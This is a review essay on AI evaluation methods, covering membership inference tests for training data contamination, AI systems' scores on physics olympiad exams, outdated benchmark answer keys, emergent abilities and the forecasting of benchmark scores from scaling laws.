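On WikiMIA, a widely used test set of Wikipedia passages, EM-MIA scored above 96% for all six models and all three text lengths. Min-K%++ averaged about 75%. The original ReCaLL, which uses known non-members, averaged 90% to 91%.

These figures are less impressive than they look because of how WikiMIA is built. Its members come from pages about events before 2017, and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that a program can separate the two groups without using the language model. Their classifier, which looked only at the words in each passage, identified 94.7% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. At the same error rate, the best membership test published at the time identified 43.2% of members, while just checking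 whether a passage mentioned a date from 2023 or later identified 52.3%.

Das and colleagues found the same problem in all eight datasets they examined, including some whose designers had tried to prevent it. One dataset contained scientific papers from February and March 2023, but GPT-4 came out that March, and its name was about 25 times more common in the later papers. Another used old books from Project Gutenberg, an online library that had changed the format of its web links between the two collections. A method that scores high on such data may be detecting dates or formatting rather than membership. The main results for EM-MIA include no blind classifier of this kind for comparison.

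Kim and colleagues acknowledged the problem with WikiMIA and built a second test set, OLMoMIA, that does not rely on dates. It uses OLMo-7B, an open model whose developers published its training data, the order of that data, and copies of the model saved during training. Members are texts from the first 100,000 training steps, and non-members are those from steps 400,000 to 500,000. They tested copies saved at 100,000 to 400,000 steps, which had been trained on the first group but not yet on the second.

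They then varied how similar the two groups were. They sorted members and non-members separately into 50 clusters of texts with similar meaning and combined them in six ways, with 500 members and 500 non-members in each set. The last two columns give EM-MIA's AUC-ROC for texts of up to 64 and up to 128 tokens.

| Set | Members | Non-members | 64 tokens | 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One cluster | The least similar cluster | 99.8% | 97.4% |
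| Medium | One cluster | A cluster of middling similarity | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| Hard | One cluster | The most similar cluster | 47.2% | 50.2% |
| Random | Random sample | Random sample | 51.4% | 50.9% |
| Mix-1 | Random sample | Same as in Hard | 88.3% | 80.8% |
| Mix-2 | Same as in Hard | Random sample | 88.4% | 77.1% |

OLMoMIA partly addresses the objection. Its labels come from a record of training instead of a guess based on dates, and its Random set is close to the random split of members and non-members that Das and colleagues recommend. On that set, EM-MIA and the other methods do no better than chance. The Easy and Medium sets have a version of the original problem, because their members and non-members differ in topic instead of date. The problem is milder in the mixed sets, where one group comes from a single cluster and the other covers many subjects.

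A difference in topic could explain the high scores. One article about football makes another easier to predict, whether or not the model trained on either, so ReCaLL ratios depend partly on whether a text and its prefix share a subject. EM-MIA may just be sorting the collection into two groups of similar texts. Two other results fit this explanation. Kim and colleagues expected texts from early in training to become harder to detect in later copies of the model, but found no consistent difference. On the Easy set with 64-token texts, the simple method based on predictability scored only 32.5%, so members were usually *less* predictable than non-members, whereas memorization should have made them more predictable.

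Running EM-MIA on a copy of OLMo saved at the very start of training would check this directly. That copy had seen neither group, so if EM-MIA could still separate them, it would be detecting their topics rather than whether the model had trained on them.

Kim and colleagues argue that a test set should cover a range of conditions, since the texts people want to check may vary. But someone looking for leaked benchmark questions would often compare an old benchmark with newly written questions. The two sets differ in date and style, just as the WikiMIA passages do, so separating them cleanly would not show that the old questions had leaked.

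### Publishing the answer to every question

Several doubts about the paraphrase test come from missing data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper that cites several papers from the workshop, argues that researchers should publish results for each question as well as overall scores. A release would include the question, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. The proposed format also records the original question separately from the version the model received, which suits a paraphrase test. If Navarro Carranza published this data, readers could count the answers that changed in each direction, see how many questions had kept their original wording and look for changes in meaning.

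OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions, is meant to show that this is practical. One analysis covers 1,000 logic puzzles about which animals are afraid of which. Grouping the puzzles by which models got them right largely sorted them by correct answer, with the "sheep" puzzles in one group and nearly all the "wolf" puzzles in another. This suggests that the scores partly reflect a model's tendency to name certain animals, which an overall score would hide.

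Publishing questions and answers could make contamination worse, but the paper argues that developers could use the published questions to filter their training data, and that researchers can delay publication, restrict access or keep some questions private. Each team would have little extra work to do, because the responses already exist once the test is over, but maintaining a shared archive would take continuing effort.

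Secrecy is less of an obstacle to finding the missing counts, b and c, than to the other checks, because the counts require only a record of whether each answer was right before and after rewording. A researcher can publish that record without revealing any questions. Checking whether the rewrites changed the meaning does require the text, but the ARC questions are already public, so publishing their paraphrases would add little risk.

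## Tests on new problems and across models of different dates and sizes

The most direct protection against leaked questions is a test written after the model's training. Qiu and colleagues therefore tested Physics Supernova, the AI system in the workshop's physics talk, on the theory exam of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad (IPhO), which contestants sat on 21 July. The system runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose stable version was released on 17 June, according to *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a later study of science olympiads. The model is therefore very unlikely to have trained on the problems, although Zhao and colleagues warn that a release date does not prove this.

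New problems can still use familiar physics. Qiu and colleagues rated one of the exam's ten parts common, seven rare and two novel, based on how often similar material had appeared in earlier olympiads. The system earned full marks in every run on the common part, which was about the Bohr model of the atom. It earned 54% of the marks on a novel part about Cox's timepiece, an old clock design, and 94% on the other novel part, which needed less calculation. Unfamiliar physics alone therefore does not explain where it lost marks.

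### How Physics Supernova works

Physics Supernova is an agent, a program that lets a language model choose and carry out a series of actions. A "manager" model receives a problem and works in rounds. In each round it writes down its next step, writes code that calls a tool, and adds the result to the information it already has. It follows no fixed sequence of steps and stops when it has answered every sub-question.

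One tool sends a high-resolution figure to a vision model with a narrow request, such as to read a value from a graph. Another reviews the answers for errors, including physically impossible results. A third summarises progress. The manager and the tools all run on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so any improvement over Gemini alone comes from how the agent organises the work.

Human experts, including former olympiad medallists, graded five runs on each problem against the official marking scheme, which gives points for individual steps. Qiu and colleagues also tested the agent without each of its two main tools. The table gives average scores, with the standard deviation across runs.

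| System | Problem 1 (of 10) | Problem 2 (of 10) | Problem 3 (of 10) | Total (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 9.02 ± 0.11 | 6.08 ± 0.77 | 8.40 ± 0.27 | 23.5 ± 0.8 |
| Without the figure tool | 8.58 ± 0.19 | 5.98 ± 0.54 | 8.26 ± 0.24 | 22.8 ± 0.6 |
| Without the reviewer | 8.62 ± 0.16 | 5.54 ± 0.61 | 8.26 ± 0.15 | 22.4 ± 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 8.46 ± 0.16 | 5.30 ± 0.99 | 7.66 ± 0.51 | 21.4 ± 1.1 |

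On theory, the full agent's average score would have placed 14th among the 406 contestants. Gemini alone, without any tools, would have placed 30th, with a score within the gold medallists' range. Their median theory score was 22.8 and their lowest was 19.4.

With only five runs per system, some of these differences could be due to chance. A rough check divides the difference between two averages by its standard error,

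SE = √(s₁²/5 + s₂²/5)

where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. For samples this small, a ratio above about 2.3 is conventionally significant. The full agent's lead over Gemini alone has a ratio of about 3.5. Removing the reviewer gives about 2.5, which is borderline, and removing the figure tool gives only 1.6. On Problem 1, however, the ratio for the figure tool is about 4.5. That problem requires precise readings from graphs, and in one task the tool cut the average reading error from 0.015 to 0.004 MHz. The evidence for the figure tool is therefore good on the kind of question it was meant for, though weak for the exam as a whole.

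The experiment has other limits that more runs would not address. It used three problems, which are a small sample of physics, and the agent did not take the experimental exam, which carries 20 of the olympiad's 50 points. The main text does not mention whether the graders knew which system had produced an answer. Knowing this could influence whether they gave credit for a step, which matters when a tool's apparent effect is 0.7 points out of 30.

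Zhao and colleagues had two physics olympiad gold medallists grade Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to the same exam, and the model scored 24.1 points. That is 2.7 points more than Qiu and colleagues reported for the same model, a larger gap than the agent's 2.1-point advantage over Gemini alone. The teams may have presented the questions differently or graded with different strictness, and chance may also have played a part. The comparison between the agent and Gemini alone, a method evaluation in the best paper's terms, is more reliable than the claim that the agent ranks 14th in the world, because the ranking depends on the absolute score.

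### Physics olympiads in 2026

Later systems have far surpassed Physics Supernova's 2025 score. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Huang, 2026) reports full marks on the same exam in all five runs. Huang's agent uses Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to write several solutions to each sub-problem and combine them. Huang acknowledges that the problems could have been in the model's training data, since Google released it after the olympiad.

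Huang also found three errors in the official materials. In one graph, the speed of objects orbiting a galaxy falls faster with distance than physics allows. A contestant who read the graph correctly could calculate a mass outside the range that the marking scheme accepts. Only 0.1 points depended on that value. Huang corrected the errors before testing, so the perfect scores are for a slightly different exam from the one contestants sat.

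Zhao and colleagues gave the theory exam from the 2026 International Physics Olympiad to 14 models that developers had released by May. The problems were new to the models. The olympiad ran from 4 to 12 July, according to *Two silver and three bronze medals at the 56th International Physics Olympiad* (2026). Scores ranged from 20.75 to 29.75 out of 30, and six models tied for the highest score.

All 14 models did better on the 2026 exam than on the 2025 one, even though the 2025 problems had been public for longer. GPT-5.5 rose from 22.08 to 29.75. If leaked solutions were the main reason for high scores, one would expect higher scores on the 2025 exam. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the exams may differ in difficulty and Zhao and colleagues gave every model a text-only version of the 2025 exam but showed eight of them the original pages in 2026.

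Zhang, Dev and colleagues found in *Test of Time* that the pattern of scores over time could change greatly when a language model wrote the questions, compared with fill-in-the-blank questions taken directly from the same material. This is another reason for caution about comparing old and new questions, because researchers often treat a fall in scores on material from after a model's training as a sign that older questions leaked.

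Zhao and colleagues also used an AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, for the 2026 exam. On the 2025 exam, the judge's total for each of five models was within one point of the total the medallists gave. That is accurate enough to distinguish a score of 21 from 29, but not to rank models all within a point of the maximum. Gemini 3.5 Flash also graded its own answers. It was one of the six models that tied at 29.75, but it averaged 28.75 when Zhao and colleagues repeated the test, while GPT-5.5 scored 29.75 every time.

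Huawei's assistant Xiaoyi, also called Celia, scored 28.6 on the 2026 IPhO theory exam under the official grading standards, according to Qianlong's *华为小艺在国际物理奥赛 IPhO 2026高分超出理论金牌线，展现硬核物理推理实力* (2026), a republished company announcement. The announcement quotes the IPhO secretariat as calling this the first successful participation by generative AI models in the theory competition.

Olympiad theory exams now leave little room to measure further progress, and reported scores on harder physics benchmarks may understate how close models are to the maximum. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Sous (2026) had physicists review questions, reference solutions and models' answers from six benchmarks. Most of the audited answers that had been marked wrong were marked that way because of faulty grading, incorrect reference solutions or unclear questions. After corrections, the average score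 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Part of the rise may come from dropping flawed questions, since Sous calculated the corrected scores only on the remaining ones. An audit can also inflate scores if it checks answers marked wrong more closely than those marked right.

### When the correct answer changes

An answer key can also become wrong because the world changes. *Time Waits for No Benchmark*, a poster at the workshop by Xunyi Jiang, Dingyi Chang and Xin Xu, examined this problem in tests of factual knowledge. In one benchmark from 2023, the answer key lists "China" as the world's most populous country, so a model that answers "India", which is now correct, is marked wrong.

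The accepted abstract describes ten models. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, a later version, report results for eight, released between July 2023 and September 2024. They first used a language model to pick out time-sensitive questions, whose answers are factual but can change. They then searched Wikipedia and the wider web on 18 and 19 July 2025 for current answers, and compared these with the benchmark's answers and each model's answers. For the time-sensitive questions, they calculated three measures:

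- The dataset drift score is the share of questions on which the benchmark's answer differs from the current one.
- The evaluation misleading rate is the share on which a model gives the current answer and the benchmark marks it wrong.
- The temporal alignment gap is the model's accuracy against current facts minus its accuracy against the benchmark's answers.

The table shows the first two measures, with GPT-4o mini as the example model. The last column is the misleading rate multiplied by the share of time-sensitive questions, which gives the points the model wrongly loses on the whole benchmark.

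| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score | Misleading rate | Points lost overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.22% | 37.05% | 19.92% | 0.4 |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.76% | 63.78% | 17.11% | 2.4 |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.19% | 24.19% | 24.06% | 2.5 |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.58% | 36.88% | 23.13% | 4.5 |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.15% | 28.26% | 22.10% | 2.5 |

The problem is much smaller for a whole benchmark than the drift scores suggest, because most questions have stable answers. A loss of 2 to 5 points could still reverse the ranking of two closely matched models. The net loss is smaller than the last column shows, since a model sometimes gains a point by giving an outdated answer that the benchmark still accepts.

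BoolQ's drift score conflicts with the paper's other figures. GPT-4o mini matched the current answer on 77.78% of the time-sensitive questions. On 17.11% of these questions, it matched the current answer but not the benchmark's, so it matched both on 60.67%. At most 39.33% of the benchmark's answers to these questions can therefore be outdated. The drift scores for BoolQ and Natural Questions are also identical to Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy against current facts, which suggests a copying error.

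The search for current answers introduces errors. Human reviewers judged 89.5% of a sample of 105 retrieved answers to be accurate, so a benchmark with no outdated answers could appear to have drifted by about 10%. GPT-4o mini also helped extract the "current" answers from the search results, which could make its own answers look more up to date than those of other models.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable to outdated benchmarks because they more often know the current answer. Their results only partly support this. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B have high misleading rates, but in the Llama family the average rate across the five benchmarks fell slightly, from 12.1% for Llama 2 7B in 2023 to 11.0% for Llama 3.1 8B a year later. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 17.0%, compared with 14.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version released at the same time. A model's size and general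 knowledge may therefore matter as much as its release date.

BoolQ also shows that an outdated answer can be correct. The benchmark normally supplies a passage with each question. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B's temporal alignment gap was +2.67 points, so its answers matched current facts slightly better than the benchmark's answers. With the passage, the gap was −12.22 points. Jiang and colleagues see this as outdated text misleading the model. But in a test of reading comprehension, the model should follow the passage, so the same answer would be correct.

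### Sudden gains and all-or-nothing scoring

The physics results also illustrate the dispute over whether sudden gains, known as emergent abilities, reflect a change in the model or only the way researchers score it. Physics Supernova earned 78% of the available points on the 2025 exam, and Huang's agent later earned 100%. The averages and spreads in Qiu and colleagues' results imply that no run of Physics Supernova earned full marks on any problem. If only completely correct problems had earned credit, Physics Supernova would have scored zero out of three and Huang's agent three out of three, and the same improvement would have looked like a new ability appearing suddenly.

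Jason Wei and colleagues brought the term "emergent abilities" into wide use for language models in 2022. The following year, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the apparent jumps came from the choice of metric. All-or-nothing scoring distorts results on a ten-step task even more than on sums with five-digit answers, if errors are again independent:

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
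|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

A model with an accuracy of 0.5 per step would usually fail every question in a 100-question test. Developers could raise its per-step accuracy from 0.3 to 0.5 and see no change in the score.

The later jump still matters. Someone who needs the whole task done gets little from a model that succeeds 11% of the time and much more from one that succeeds 60% of the time. In a test of whether a model can carry out a ten-step cyberattack, whole-task success measures the immediate danger, while accuracy per step can give earlier warning. The calculation does not prove that accuracy per step always improves smoothly. If a jump remains after researchers give credit for partial success, the scoring rule cannot fully explain it.

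The format of a test can hide an ability too. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), an account of the competition on evaluation early in training, compares two versions of MMLU on small models. The multiple-choice version gave no meaningful signal, while a text-completion version gave a clearer one. Part of what seems to emerge with size may therefore be skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

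Fine-tuning a model on a task also moves the point at which an ability emerges towards less capable models, according to deep-diver's summary of a 2024 paper by Charlie Snell and colleagues. A small model that fails a test may therefore need only a little fine-tuning to show some of the ability, so developers can look for it before they train a larger model.

### Predicting scores from smaller models

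In the 2024 paper *Observational Scaling Laws*, the organiser Yangjun Ruan worked with Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto to fit scaling laws to existing models, using the published scores of about 100 of them. They found that a few underlying dimensions of ability explained most of the differences in benchmark scores, and that model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned computing power into ability. Several abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly followed a smooth S-shaped curve, which the researchers could predict from weaker models.

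Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, took a more direct approach. Earlier methods often predict a model's loss from its training budget and then its benchmark score from the loss, so errors in the first step carry over into the second. Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, predict the score from the budget in one step. They found that a power law describes the logarithm of accuracy well on several popular benchmarks when the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. In simple form,

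−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

where C is the training budget and A and α are constants to fit. Their models had up to 17 billion parameters and trained on up to 350 billion tokens.

The ten-step example helps to explain why logarithms are useful here. If *p* is the accuracy per step, then

−log(p¹⁰) = 10 × (−log p)

The logarithm turns repeated multiplication into a constant factor. If accuracy per step follows the power law, so does success on the whole task, with the same α and a value of A ten times as large. Suppose α = 0.3 and a model succeeds on 10% of tasks. Each tenfold increase in budget roughly halves −log(accuracy), so success rises to about 32%, then 56%, then 75%. A developer can forecast these gains from a single formula, even though they look uneven on an ordinary chart. The approach needs small models that sometimes succeed, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

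One formula may not fit every task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that some scores level off, and others get worse, as models grow. It replaces the formula with a neural network that learns from the training histories of public models. The network forecasts a score from a model's earlier scores and its loss on individual tokens. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a method that assumes an S-shaped curve. The network also worked on model families it had not trained on.

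A low average error can still include large misses. Forecasts that were off by 1 point on 60 tasks and by 12 points on the other six would also have an average error of 2 points. If those six were the tasks with sudden gains, the method would fail where developers most need a forecast.
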